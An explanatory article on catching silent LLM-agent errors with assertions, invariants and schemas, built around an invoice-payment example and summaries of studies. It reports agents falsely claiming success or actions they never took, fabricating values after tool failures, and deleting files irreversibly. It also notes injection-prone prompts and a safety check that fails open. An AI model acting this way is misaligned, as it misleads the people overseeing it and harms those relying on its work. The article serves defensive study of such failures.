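# Turning silent model errors into detectable failures with assertions and invariants

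## What is a silent error, and how can a check make it visible?

A large language model (LLM) takes text as input and produces text. An LLM agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop with other software, so that the model's output decides what the software does next, such as which file it opens, which record it changes or whom it pays. Ordinary software often crashes or shows an error message when it goes wrong, but a model's mistakes frequently produce no such signal. For example, the model may return a wrong number in the right format, and every later step then uses it. A silent error is a wrong output or action that raises no error signal in the system that produced it. Assertions (conditions, written as code, that must be true at a given point in a program's run) and invariants (conditions that must stay true across all permitted steps) can turn some of these errors into explicit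 failures.

In most agents, the model only produces text, and ordinary code called the harness sends the model its instructions, reads the reply and runs whatever the reply asks for. A tool call is a request from the model to run software, for example to look up an order or send a payment. The harness passes the result back to the model as text. A schema describes, in a form that code can read, which fields a piece of data must have and their types and permitted values. Shared state, such as a database row or a running record of the task, holds results that later steps need. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 40 open-source agent systems and defines an "LLM call site" as a place where a program builds a request, calls a model and acts on the reply. It reports up to 57 of these in a single system.

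For example, an agent might read the supplier invoice below, match it to a purchase order (the buyer's record of what it agreed to buy), post it to the ledger and pay it.

| | Quantity | Unit price | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| First item | 12 | 45.00 | 540.00 |
| Second item | 3 | 120.00 | 360.00 |
| Subtotal | | | 900.00 |
| Tax at 20% | | | 180.00 |
| Total | | | 1,080.00 |

Suppose the model fills the total field with the words "see attached". The schema requires a number there, so the harness rejects the reply and stops the run with a message that names the field. This is a loud error, and it does little harm because the run stops before anyone has paid anything.

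Suppose the model swaps two digits and returns 1,800.00. That is a positive number with two decimals and an ordinary amount for an invoice, and the harness stores it. If the matching step compares only the supplier and the order number, it finds the order. The ledger entry balances because the accounting software writes 1,800.00 on both sides. The bank transfers 720.00 too much and returns a confirmation, so every step has reported success.

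### Components that stop and components that carry on

Engineers of fault-tolerant computers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause, such as a worn chip, a programming mistake or, here, whatever in the model or the scan led to the misreading. An error is the wrong state that results, here the 1,800.00 in the agent's record. A failure is the wrong service that the outside world receives, here the overpayment. A check has to act between the error and the failure, which may be seconds apart, or weeks if the company pays its suppliers monthly.

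Ideally, an error would never leave the component where it occurs. *Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) bases a design method on a processor that halts in response to any internal failure, before the effects become visible. *Byzantine Generals in Action* (Schneider) adds that other fail-stop processors can detect the halt and read a predefined part of the halted processor's storage, which stays intact. Another processor can therefore take over, starting from data it can trust. Real hardware does not fully achieve this, and Schlichting and Schneider asked only for processors that behave this way with high probability.

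Wensley, Lamport and colleagues (1978) pointed out in *Design and Analysis of a Fault Tolerant Computer for Aircraft Control* that the chips of their day could fail in very complex ways and affect a unit's performance subtly. Their design therefore assumed nothing about how a unit fails and distinguished only between failed and working units. A language model is much closer to those chips than to a fail-stop processor, because its wrong answers look like its right ones.

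Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, applied the idea to software at Tandem Computers, a maker of fault-tolerant systems. He called a module fail-fast if it either functions correctly or detects the fault, signals failure and stops. Programmers make modules fail-fast by writing them defensively, so that each one routinely checks its inputs, intermediate results, outputs and data structures.

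John von Neumann's early analysis of reliable machines made from unreliable parts required 20,000-fold redundancy for a century between failures. Gray credited modules that stop when they fail with reducing that figure to two. He also examined the error logs of several dozen systems in which a twin process retried the work whenever a process stopped on a fault. Only one software fault in 132 recurred on the retry. However, the logs recorded only faults that some process detected, so the count would have missed any process that computed a wrong value and passed it on.

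A language model has no internal mechanism that guarantees it will stop when a value is wrong. For an invoice agent to fail fast, the code around the model must stop it, and that code needs a condition to test.

### Assertions and contracts

Alan Turing described such conditions in *Checking a large routine*, a talk he gave at a computing conference in Cambridge on 24 June 1949. He compared checking a program to checking a sum. Someone who receives five four-digit numbers and their total, 26,104, has to check the whole addition at one sitting because of the carries. If the sheet also shows the total of each column, the checker can take the columns separately (3 + 9 + 7 + 3 + 7 = 29 for the hundreds) and finish with one small addition. Turing wanted programmers to supply assertions about the states the machine can reach, so that someone else could verify them one at a time, like the column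 totals.

Turing's example computed n! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n) by repeated addition. Filliâtre's *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)* restates it with the kinds of condition programmers use today. The precondition, which must hold before an operation starts, is that n is at least 0. The postcondition, which must hold when the operation finishes, is that the result equals n!. The invariant is that a running variable u equals r! every time the program returns to the top of its main loop, with r counting up towards n.

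The talk had little effect. Wiedijk (2016), in *A large routine*, thinks Turing's contemporaries failed to appreciate it, and Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, says Robert Floyd rediscovered the idea 18 years later. Floyd attached a proposition to every arrow of a program's flowchart and required that, for every command, whenever the proposition on the way in is true, the proposition on the way out is true too. If every command meets this requirement, then by induction a program that starts in a permitted state can only finish in a state that satisfies its final proposition.

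*An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) introduced the standard notation for this idea, now usually written {P} C {Q}. It means that if P is true before the command C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition, and together they form the operation's contract. (Hoare originally wrote P{Q}R, with Q for the program.)

Hoare's worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, leaving a quotient q and a remainder r. The postcondition is that r is smaller than y and that x = r + y × q. The equation is also the invariant. Each round subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q, and the equation still holds afterward because (r − y) + y × (1 + q) = r + y × q. Hoare called this postcondition necessary but not sufficient for correctness. One reason is that his rules didn't prove that the program ever finishes. The condition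 is also weak enough that a program could satisfy it for every positive y by setting x, q and r to zero, without dividing anything. Since the notation was introduced, a condition could literally require less than its author meant, and silent errors can occur when it does.

Turing, Floyd and Hoare wanted proofs about programs, but a computer can also evaluate the same conditions while the program runs. According to course slides from the University of Washington, a false assertion in C ends the program with a message that gives the file and line number. Many programmers switch assertions off in released software to save running time. The slides also give the opposing view, that corrupting data on real runs is worse than corrupting it during debugging. Hoare's early customers shared that view. *Assertions* (Hoare, 2003) describes a 1960s compiler whose programs checked every array access against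 the array's bounds, which slowed them significantly. The customers knew how often the check failed in production, and they did not want even the option to remove it.

Bertrand Meyer's design by contract moved the emphasis to the boundaries between the parts of a program. Jelliffe (2018), in *Alan Turing and Tony Hoare on Assertions*, contrasts this with the approach of Turing and Hoare, who cared just as much about values in the middle of a calculation. The boundary matters more for an agent, because the program can test what goes into a language model and what comes out, but nobody can place an assertion inside the model.

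### When the command is a model call

Hoare's 1969 paper opens with the claim that all the properties of a program can, in principle, be deduced from its text. This does not hold for a model call, because the text contains only an instruction to send a prompt and store the reply, and almost nothing about the reply follows from that instruction. Weng and colleagues write the command as C = M(π(x)), where the prompt template π turns the program's current state x into a request and the model M answers it. The code does not fix M's behaviour, which varies from run to run and which the input can steer. The postcondition therefore never holds by construction and, in their words, "holds only where the program checks it".

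Weng and colleagues rank constraints by how strongly the program enforces them. A "prompt-only" constraint is a request to the model, such as an instruction to copy the total exactly. It fails whenever the model makes a mistake or follows a conflicting instruction in the invoice. For a "code-checked" constraint, the program tests the reply and rejects or repairs a bad value, so only a bug in the test can let a violation through. A "capability-bound" constraint cannot fail because the call lacks the means to break it. For example, a step that reads invoices but has no payment tool cannot pay anyone. Having some checks doesn't mean having the right ones. Weng and colleagues found code checks both before and after the call at 82% of call sites, but a fully satisfied contract at 5.3%.

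The invoice agent also needs a postcondition that the harness cannot check, however carefully it is written: the returned total must equal the total on the page. Checking this would require the true total, and finding that total is the reason for calling the model. The harness can only check weaker conditions that follow from this one, such as that the total is a number or that it equals the subtotal plus the tax. Every correct reading meets these conditions (provided the invoice has no discount or rounding line), but so do some incorrect readings.

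### A check as a set of accepted outputs

A check can be described by the outputs it accepts, regardless of how it works internally. For a given input, let R be the set of correct outputs and A the set of outputs that the check accepts. The check catches every wrong output outside A and misses every one inside it, however wrong that output is. If the check rejects a correct output, it raises a false alarm.

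For the invoice, the set A of the check "the total is a number" contains both the correct total, 1,080.00, and the misread one, 1,800.00. "See attached" is outside A, which is why that error was loud. Adding the assertion that the total equals the subtotal plus the tax shrinks A to the single value 1,080.00, because the record already contains 900.00 and 180.00. The misread total now fails the assertion, and the run stops before anything reaches the ledger. The assertion makes the error visible, but it doesn't correct the model's reading or show which of the three figures is wrong. It also wouldn't fail if the model had misread the subtotal as 1,620.00 as well, since 1,620.00 + 180.00 is 1,800.00. Assertions can't catch errors like this, which satisfy every written rule.

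The replies that code accepts can differ greatly from those the programmer meant it to accept. STORM, a research agent in the sample of Weng and colleagues, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and requests exactly "Yes." or "No." The code then tests only whether the reply starts with "No", so any other reply approves the topic, including a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer.

When a program applies several checks, an output must pass all of them, so adding a check can only shrink the set of accepted outputs. The added check may catch more errors, but it can't remove a false alarm raised by another check. An exact check accepts every correct output under its stated assumptions, so a failure proves there is a fault somewhere if those assumptions hold. A program can then combine any number of exact checks without raising false alarms. If an assumption fails, a check may reject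 a correct output. For example, a check that subtotal plus tax equals the total will reject a correct total on an invoice with a separate discount line.

Two rates describe how well a check performs. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the check flags, P(y ∉ A | y ∉ R) for an output y. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it flags, P(y ∉ A | y ∈ R). Suppose an agent reads 1,000 invoices and gets 20 totals wrong, and a check flags 15 of those along with 10 of the 980 correct ones. Its detection rate is 75% and its false-alarm rate is about 1%. Even with so low a false-alarm rate, 10 of the 25 flags (40%) interrupt payment of an invoice the agent read correctly, and 5 wrong totals still go through.

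A check's detection rate depends as much on which errors the model makes as on the check itself. For example, when a model extracts the total from an invoice, a check that the total is a number would reject nearly all random text, but the model rarely returns random text. When it gets the total wrong, it tends to return another number, quite possibly one from elsewhere on the same page, and the check accepts any number.

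## How common are silent errors, and how much do existing agents check?

Nobody has measured a general rate of silent errors in agents. Several research groups have measured related rates, but they define "silent" differently and divide by different totals, so their percentages can't be averaged or ranked. For example, silent errors can make up a large share of failed runs even when few runs fail.

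Early work applied the word "silent" to tools. In *Tools Fail*, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave language models a calculator that returned wrong answers without an error message, and the models often accepted them. *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents, uses "silent error" for an incorrect intermediate value that still satisfies its schema, such as an outdated figure or a near-duplicate of the right item. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) applies the term to the whole path from the agent through the connecting code to the tool, because the tool alone is not always at fault. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) compares several experiments that inject faults into tools. Their numbers are not directly comparable with its own, according to the paper, but silent faults were the hardest for agents to handle across the experiments.

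### Failed runs that end on a correct-looking step

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 recorded agent runs: 1,851 on tasks in a computer terminal, 565 on software repairs and 102 on bioinformatics analyses. Human annotators looked for the first mistake in each run. They counted a decision as a mistake if it was wrong on the evidence available at the time and led away from any path that could still solve the task. Every step in the terminal and software runs was also labelled correct or incorrect.

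Rahman and colleagues call a failure silent when the run did not solve the task but its last step was labelled correct. About 84% of failed runs were silent (84.1% in the paper's text, 83.5% in a figure caption). The share was 70.7% for software tasks and 87.6% for terminal tasks.

This definition is looser than "raised no error signal". A run can print error messages along the way and still count as silent if its last step was fine. Failed runs in which the annotators marked no mistake at any step also count, and there were 588 of these, about 43% of all failures. The 84% therefore shows that the end of a run seldom reveals a failure, but it doesn't show how many failures produced no error message.

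The same study has more direct evidence on whether agents catch their own mistakes. In runs with a marked first mistake, the agent failed the task 69.5% of the time, and in 38.5% its reasoning never acknowledged the mistake. Agents that did notice usually did so because the environment had printed an error. When nothing was visibly wrong, they noticed the mistake in only about one run in seven.

Mistakes also came in clusters. In terminal runs, 5.3% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 58.1% of those that followed a wrong one. Part of this gap may arise because hard tasks produce more mistakes throughout, but a gap would also appear if later steps build on a bad result. In that case, a check that stops the run at the first mistake would prevent several more.

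Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases and still solved 72% of the tasks, while terminal agents usually noticed theirs but solved only 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to failing tests and error traces, which reveal mistakes the model misses in its reasoning. That explanation would support using checks outside the model, but the tasks also differ in other ways, and the researchers did not try removing the tests. Within each domain, agents recovered at almost the same rate whether or not they noticed the mistake (76% either way in software, 18% against 16% in the terminal).

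A run can also do damage on the way to the right final state. A safety audit of the runs flagged 65 unsafe actions. Most deleted or overwrote files and databases, and 75% were irreversible. Between 3 and 14 of the runs scored as solved included an irreversible destructive action, depending on which model judged them. A simple text-pattern search would have missed 77% of the unsafe actions.

The terminal and software runs came from models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which their makers have since replaced, so current agents may make fewer mistakes. But newer models were still poor at finding the mistakes in these runs. The best of six located the exact first mistake in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs.

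### Agents that report success

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied a narrower problem called false success, in which an agent claims to have completed a task but the system's state shows otherwise. For example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has processed a refund, but the database has no record of one. Advani used 9,876 runs by eight model families on tau2-bench, a simulated customer-service test that compares the final state with the correct one, and used text patterns to sort the closing messages of the 1,730 failed runs. About 36% claimed a completed action, 44% admitted failure or handed the customer over, and the rest were ambiguous. A hand check of 200 messages agreed with the pattern-based labels 91.5% of the time.

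False success made up just under half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks, or about 10% of all runs in those tasks. Its share of failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. That model tended to reason about why its action should have worked without looking up whether it had.

In the telecom tasks, only 3% of failures were false successes. The simulated customer could independently check the system's state, which may have kept the agents' claims accurate. Advani presents this only as a hypothesis because it rests on one domain with 15 cases.

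Advani found a higher overall share, 75.8% of failures, on AppWorld, a test in which coding agents operate simulated email, shopping and payment apps. These agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish, so the count doesn't depend on interpreting their prose. However, the count excludes two of the four agent designs because they always wrote "success", along with 3,120 runs that recorded no status. The models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, were also old by 2026. The figure covers only failures in this filtered set and is weak evidence about agents in general.

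Advani tested whether another model could read an agent's transcript and judge whether the task succeeded. Five judge models were tried with several prompts, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of false from genuine successes. Supplying the full task specification didn't help. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages, which false successes also contain. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 0.83 on new tasks. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false successes, but half of its flags were false alarms. Advani recommends using the classifier to choose which runs a person should review, and suggests comparing the agent's claims directly with the system's state where the stakes are high.

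Models sometimes make false claims even when they haven't failed at a task. *Empty Commitments* (2026) tested four open-weight models as assistants with no tools, and 8.7% of their replies claimed an action that never happened, such as setting a reminder. When the models had a memory tool, 10.4% of replies said a preference had been saved although the model had made no call to save it. A harness could detect this kind of error by checking its log for the call, provided it can recognise the claim in the model's prose.

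### When a tool returns nothing usable

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied how a model responds when a tool fails. Each question asked for a value that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance. They forced the model to call the tool and returned an unusable result every time, even when the model retried. They called a reply dishonest if it presented an unsupported value without a warning, or if it declined to answer and blamed an invented policy or limitation. Under a short business-style prompt, 14.1% of the replies to 688 questions were dishonest.

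The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool had reported its own failure.

| What the tool returned | Reported status | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| A redacted value | ok | 45.3% |
| Malformed content in place of the value | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| A response without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
| No data | ok | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
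| A server error | error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | error | 0.0% |

The six kinds of failure with an "ok" status average 18.8%. The overall figure of 14.1% comes from a test in which all eight kinds of failure were equally common, which is unlikely in any real system.

These results suggest that a harness could prevent much of the dishonesty by converting an unusable result into an explicit error before passing it to the model. Sethi and colleagues proposed this but did not test it. This should be easy when a balance field contains "[REDACTED]", but it is harder when the balance is outdated, because an outdated balance looks exactly like a current one.

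One experiment tested an instruction that makes the model write a line reading either OK or FAILED before its answer. The instruction cut the share of dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.87%, and ordinary code can read the line. However, every tool result in the experiment was unusable, so the check's false-alarm rate (how often a model would write FAILED above a good value) is unknown.

Sethi and colleagues also read the standard prompts of nine frameworks for building agents. None of the prompts included instructions for what to do when a tool fails. The three prompts they tested led to dishonest replies in 12% to 25% of cases, though the test procedure was not the same for all three. Most of the work tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and used a larger Gemini model as the judge. The researchers checked the judge against human labels on only 30 replies. Three other models showed the same pattern in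 a smaller set of conditions.

Models don't always report a visible failure honestly, despite the zeros in the table. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) gave six models the record of a tool call that had already failed, and in 22.8% of the baseline replies, the model claimed a success that the record did not support. In one example, a model claimed to have verified a web page after the browser timed out. The results may differ because Sethi and colleagues asked for a specific value, and a model may admit more readily that it lacks a number than that it didn't finish a job.

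Agents also rarely repeat a call that returned partial data. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), they did so in only 55 of 609 runs. Most fabrication occurred in runs that retried a failing call at most once. Even DeepSeek, which fabricated least of the models tested, did so in 27.2% of its runs in which a tool reported partial success. A monitor that compared answers with the tools' outputs largely missed fabrications based on truncated data, because those answers matched what the agent had received.

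All these experiments used deliberately created failures, and there is little evidence on how often real tools return bad results with a normal status. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) ran an automatic detector over 53,078 recorded responses from 427 public tools, and it flagged 0.80% of them. Not every flag was confirmed, and the detector misses some faults, so the true rate could be lower or higher. The flags were concentrated in 54 of the tools, so an agent's risk depends heavily on which tools it uses.

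The same work injected faults modelled on real production incidents. Corrupted values spread to later steps in roughly one in five of the runs where this could be tracked, and about two thirds of those runs still passed the test of the final result. Rahman and colleagues and Advani look for silent errors only among failed runs, so their studies would not count the errors in runs that passed.

### What existing agents check

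Whether such errors are detected depends partly on the code around the model. Missing checks are hard to count because they leave no trace in that code. Weng and colleagues therefore needed a standard that did not come from the code, and they built one with four separate instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

One instance read each call site and described what the call must achieve, without mentioning the code's existing checks. A second instance received only this description and derived an expected contract from it. Each constraint in the contract had to prevent a concrete possible failure, accept every legitimate output, and not already be implied by the other constraints. A third instance listed the constraints in the actual code without access to the expected contract, and a fourth compared the two lists. This produced 2,699 expected and 5,017 implemented constraints for 496 call sites.

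Of the 917 kinds of output that the programs took from these calls, 48% could determine which operation ran next or were run as code. In 73% of those cases, the output never reached a person.

Programs enforced 78% of their existing constraints, mostly with code checks. But for 67% of the constraints on the request itself, such as instructions and output formats, they only asked the model to comply. Some of these can't be tested, such as an instruction to reason carefully, but 268 concerned form and could have been checked in code. For example, the finance agent TradingAgents asks for at most eight market indicators with exact names, but its code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

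The programs did not meet 63% of the constraints in the expected contracts. Usually the program checked the property only for some values or along some paths (39% of all expected constraints). Another 15% had no counterpart in the code. The remaining gaps were checks that came too late or were too weak (4%) and code that permitted what the constraint forbade (5%). Constraints on replies had the highest gap rate, 72%, although programs enforced in code nearly all the constraints they did place on replies. Programs commonly checked whether a reply could be parsed but did not check its meaning.

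This explains why 82% of call sites had checks on both sides of the call but only 5.3% (26 of 492) fully satisfied their contracts. The 5.3% is also a strict measure, because a single partly met constraint disqualifies a site. If a site had four constraints and each had an independent 37% chance of being met, only about 2% of sites would pass. The median site satisfied a third of its contract, which better reflects typical practice.

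All these figures depend on whether the expected contracts were reasonable. Two of the researchers judged every expected constraint without access to the code, and a third settled disagreements. The two agreed closely, scoring 0.95 on one measure of agreement that corrects for chance. They scored only 0.60 on another, but that measure tends to be low when reviewers approve nearly everything. The reviewers were also judging and correcting a model's proposals, which makes it easier to be lenient than writing a contract from scratch does. Another team might well have accepted fewer constraints.

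The blind design may also have leaked information about the code, because the instance that wrote the descriptions had seen it. Reviewers found 48 descriptions that were not neutral about the implementation, and removing them changed the gap rate by less than one percentage point. A leak would probably have hidden gaps by making the expected contracts resemble the code. A larger limitation is the sample of 40 popular open-source systems, each examined at one point in time. Private systems may have better or worse checks.

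Ten patterns accounted for 99% of the 1,697 gaps:

| Pattern | Gaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the call go unchecked | 330 | Continue does not check the prompt before the call |
| The model has more authority than it needs | 90 | OpenManus lets its planner delete plans |
| The prompt leaves part of the task unstated | 242 | CodeWhale does not tell its router that the user's request is data |
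| The program alters the input or fails to mark it off | 93 | PentAGI inserts raw tool output into the prompt |
| The code checks only part of the format | 249 | STORM writes an empty section into an article |
| The code accepts the content as it is | 253 | AgenticSeek keeps a summary even if it is empty |
| An invalid reply leads to a default action | 146 | JARVIS treats any reply without "yes" as a decision to use no tool |
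| The code runs an action without checking that it was on offer | 138 | Goose accepts names of tools it never offered |
| Only the prompt states a rule that code should check | 43 | Gemini CLI trusts the model's report that nothing changed |
| The check covers only some paths | 101 | SWE-agent enforces one action per reply with only one of its parsers |

Default actions are especially dangerous in a safety check. Gemini CLI, a coding agent, has an optional feature that uses a model to check whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. If the request fails or the reply is empty or unreadable, the code allows the call. Two later guards would block the call if the check reported a failure, but the code has already turned the failure into an ordinary approval.

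Calls whose output directed what the program did lacked 61% of their expected constraints, compared with 66% for other calls, so developers had not concentrated their checks where a wrong reply could do the most damage. When Weng and colleagues investigated the gaps further, they found that most posed no security threat. However, more than half of the dangerous mechanisms they identified could be triggered, and in every one of those cases a small code change stopped the original attack.

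## What do types, ranges and schemas catch, and what do they let through?

Programs check the format of a model's reply far more often than its meaning. For a tool call, the format rules usually come from a typed interface that declares the tool's name, its parameters and the values each parameter may take. The harness checks every proposed call against this declaration before running the tool.

*Try, Check and Retry* (2026) applies a basic schema check with three rules. The named tool must exist, the call must use only declared parameters and include every required one, and every value must have the declared type. The "Schema Gate" in *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) also checks enumerations (closed lists of permitted values). When it rejects a call, the harness skips the tool and sends a list of the missing fields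 and wrong types to a repair step.

Suppose the invoice agent records invoices through a tool that takes a supplier number, an order number, an invoice date, a currency, a total and, optionally, a due date. The invoice is in euros and dated 4 March 2026, and no supplier bills more than 50,000 at a time. Each rule stops some mistakes and accepts others:

| Rule | A mistake it stops | A mistake it accepts |
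|---|---|---|
| The call must include a total | The model leaves the total out | The model gives the subtotal, 900.00 |
| The total must be a number | "see attached" | 1,800.00 |
| The total must be above 0 and at most 50,000 | 108,000, after a lost decimal point | 1,800.00 |
| The currency must be EUR, GBP or USD | "euro" | USD |
| Dates must have the form year-month-day | 04/03/2026 | 2026-04-03, with day and month swapped |
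| The call may not include unknown parameters | A due date under the name "due_dat" | The wrong date under the right name |
| Supplier numbers start with V, order numbers with P | The order number in the supplier field | Another supplier's number |

Rejecting unknown parameters matters most for optional fields. If the agent misspells a required field, the call fails because the real field is missing. If it misspells an optional due date, the tool can ignore it, apply the standard payment term and report success. Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, ignores extra fields in its default mode, which Amit Verma (2026) used in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* Similarly, a search tool that ignores a misnamed filter returns records the agent meant to exclude. *VoiceAgentBench* (2025), a test of voice assistants, counts an extra parameter as a failure.

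Programming languages can keep supplier numbers and order numbers apart by giving them different types, even if both are strings of digits. JSON, the text format that most tool calls use, has only general types such as string and number, so the value itself must show which kind of number it is, for example with a prefix. The value must also include its unit, because a number field accepts 1080 whether it means euros or cents.

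### Narrowing the accepted set

A more specific type can exclude more wrong calls. If the tool requires an amount of money to include both a number and a currency, it rejects a total without a currency, whereas a tool that takes only a number might default to the company's own currency. The code that compares the invoice with the purchase order can also reject a comparison of 1,080.00 euros with 1,080.00 dollars, which would count as a match if both were bare numbers.

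Tighter rules help even more with identifiers. The format "V followed by five digits" accepts 100,000 supplier numbers. If the company has 400 suppliers, requiring the number to exist in the vendor table reduces that to 400. If those numbers are spread evenly, a random wrong number has about a 0.4% chance of belonging to another supplier, so the lookup would catch nearly all random errors. It would miss every case where the model picks a real supplier with a similar name.

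The lookup needs code that can read the vendor table. Amit Verma points out that JSON Schema, the standard language for describing JSON data, cannot express some rules that Pydantic code can apply, such as membership checks and rules that relate several fields.

Narrower rules also cause false alarms when their assumptions fail. The limit of 50,000 would reject a valid supplier bill for a larger amount. In Amit Verma's experiment, a schema required identifiers to be lower-case and begin with a letter. It rejected "888_7th_avenue", a model's faithful identifier for an entity named after a street address. *Gecko* (2026), a simulated environment for tool calls, takes the opposite risk of accepting wrong values. After the type check, it uses a language model to judge formats and plausible ranges, and instructs that model to accept a value when in doubt.

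Amit Verma tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models on schemas with patterns, enumerations, length limits and numeric ranges, and 1,126 of 3,997 attempts failed. None of the failures was a missing field, an out-of-range number or a type error, although Pydantic's default mode converts some wrong types without raising an error. The most common failure, with 681 cases, was JSON wrapped in code-block markers. When the markers were removed, 48.0% of these replies passed. The rest broke another rule, usually a length limit, that the original error message hadn't mentioned. The schemas caught many formatting problems but few of the mistakes that types and ranges are meant to catch. Verma did not examine whether the replies that passed were correct.

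### Valid records with wrong values

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) measures the form and content of 21 models' answers separately. Each record gives the model a text, a question and a schema, and the model must return the answer as JSON. Of the records, 5,000 use Wikipedia passages, 209 use text taken from images of document pages, and 115 use meeting transcripts. The models received only text, so the results don't depend on how well they process images or audio.

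Three of the benchmark's seven metrics are most relevant here: the share of replies that satisfy the schema, the share of individual values that exactly match the correct answer, and the share of replies that match it completely. The other four give partial credit for overlapping words, or measure whether the expected fields, structure and types are present.

GPT-5.4, which came first overall, satisfied the schema on 99.3% of records. It got 79.8% of values right and 46.9% of records fully right. These averages give complex schemas more weight, and the text records account for about 93% of the total weight (the last figure leaves out the meetings altogether). Performance was much worse on the other sources, even for the model with the best value accuracy on each:

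| Source | Best model | Satisfies the schema | Values right | Records fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 83.0% | 52.6% |
| Text from page images | Gemma-4-31B | 99.5% | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Meeting transcripts | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86.0% | 23.7% | 0.9% at most |

Some of the mismatches are real errors. In one meeting, the target market was people aged 15 to 35, and a model returned "25 to 35". Others are harmless. "First of December" scores zero if the expected answer is "December 1st", and a list with the right items in the wrong order loses credit for every item out of place. Singh and colleagues give examples of both kinds but no count, so the table overstates the true error rate by an unknown amount. They also switched reasoning off wherever they could, and newer models have replaced several of those they tested. Their company, JigsawStack, makes Interfaze-Beta,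 which ranked sixth.

The text results give a rough estimate of how many wrong records a schema check catches. GPT-5.4 broke the schema on about 0.03% of text records, but 51.4% of its records were at least partly wrong, so the check flagged about one wrong record in 1,700. Even if half of the mismatches were harmless, that would rise only to about one in 850. GPT-OSS-20B, the weakest model, broke the schema on 14.2% of records and got 62.4% at least partly wrong, so the check caught about 23% of its wrong records. As models get better at following schemas, the check catches a smaller share of wrong records, unless the models' values improve just as quickly.

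Wrong values also remain common under more lenient scoring. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington et al., 2026) tested six models on 35 PDF documents, including credit agreements, resumes and company financial reports. Each field has its own scoring rule, such as an exact match for identifiers, a small tolerance for amounts, or a language model's judgement of whether two names mean the same thing. Among the outputs that satisfied the schema, 72.9% of fields passed. These were probably the easier cases, since the models often failed to produce valid output for the harder documents.

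*Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic invoices and complaints, which are closer to the running example. An automatic scorer flagged a possible content error in 642 of 1,194 records that passed the schema. All the records came from one small, old model, GPT-4o mini, and no person confirmed the errors.

### Enforcing the schema while the model writes

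In constrained generation, the software that runs the model blocks any next token (a word or part of a word) that would break the schema. This guarantees the form of the reply, but not that its content is correct.

Enforcing a schema can even reduce the number of valid outputs. When Ferguson and colleagues put the schema in the prompt, 51% of outputs were valid (107 of 210). When they used the providers' schema-enforced modes instead, 37% were valid (77 of 210). Most of the drop came from schemas that the providers rejected because their enforced modes support only part of JSON Schema. Every provider rejected the resume schema, which had produced 26 valid outputs when it was in the prompt. Such rejections are at least easy to detect. The largest schema, with 369 fields for financial reports, produced no valid output either way.

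Enforcing the schema had mixed effects on whether the values were correct. GPT-5's share of correct fields in credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%, which Ferguson and colleagues attribute to the burden of following the schema. But the test had only ten agreements with 13 fields each, and every field in an invalid output counts as wrong, so two failed documents could account for the whole drop. On research papers, enforcement raised GPT-5.2's share of correct fields from 6.2% to 51.0%. Without enforcement, GPT-5.2's invalid outputs were all empty replies.

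Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026), in *LLMStructBench*, give a clearer view of how enforcement changes the mix of errors. They tested 22 open models, with GPT-4o as a reference, on 995 synthetic work emails such as support tickets and sick-leave requests. GPT-4o had written the emails from known records, and the researchers checked them by hand. One test put the schema and an example in the prompt, and another also enforced the schema. The totals across models were:

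| Outcome | Schema in the prompt | Schema also enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct replies | 7,791 | 7,646 |
| Replies without usable JSON | 1,597 | 18 |
| Missing fields or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |

The first two rows count replies and the last two count individual mistakes. Enforcement almost eliminated unreadable replies, but the number of fully correct ones didn't rise. Some of the additional wrong values must come from replies that were previously unreadable. That can't explain all of them, because the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had almost no unreadable replies to begin with, and its fully correct replies still fell from 433 to 364. After enforcement, each of its faulty replies contained a wrong value.

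A system that depends on noticing errors is worse off when wrong values of the right type replace unreadable replies or missing fields. An unreadable reply stops the run, and a missing field fails the check for required fields, but a wrong value of the right type goes through.

Required fields may add to the problem. If an invoice shows no due date and the enforced schema demands one, the model has to write a date. Ferguson and colleagues distinguish omission, where the model leaves out a value that is in the document, from hallucination, where it fills in a value that isn't. A check for required fields catches only omission. If the schema permits an explicit null, the model doesn't have to invent a date, and the harness can handle the null as a missing date.

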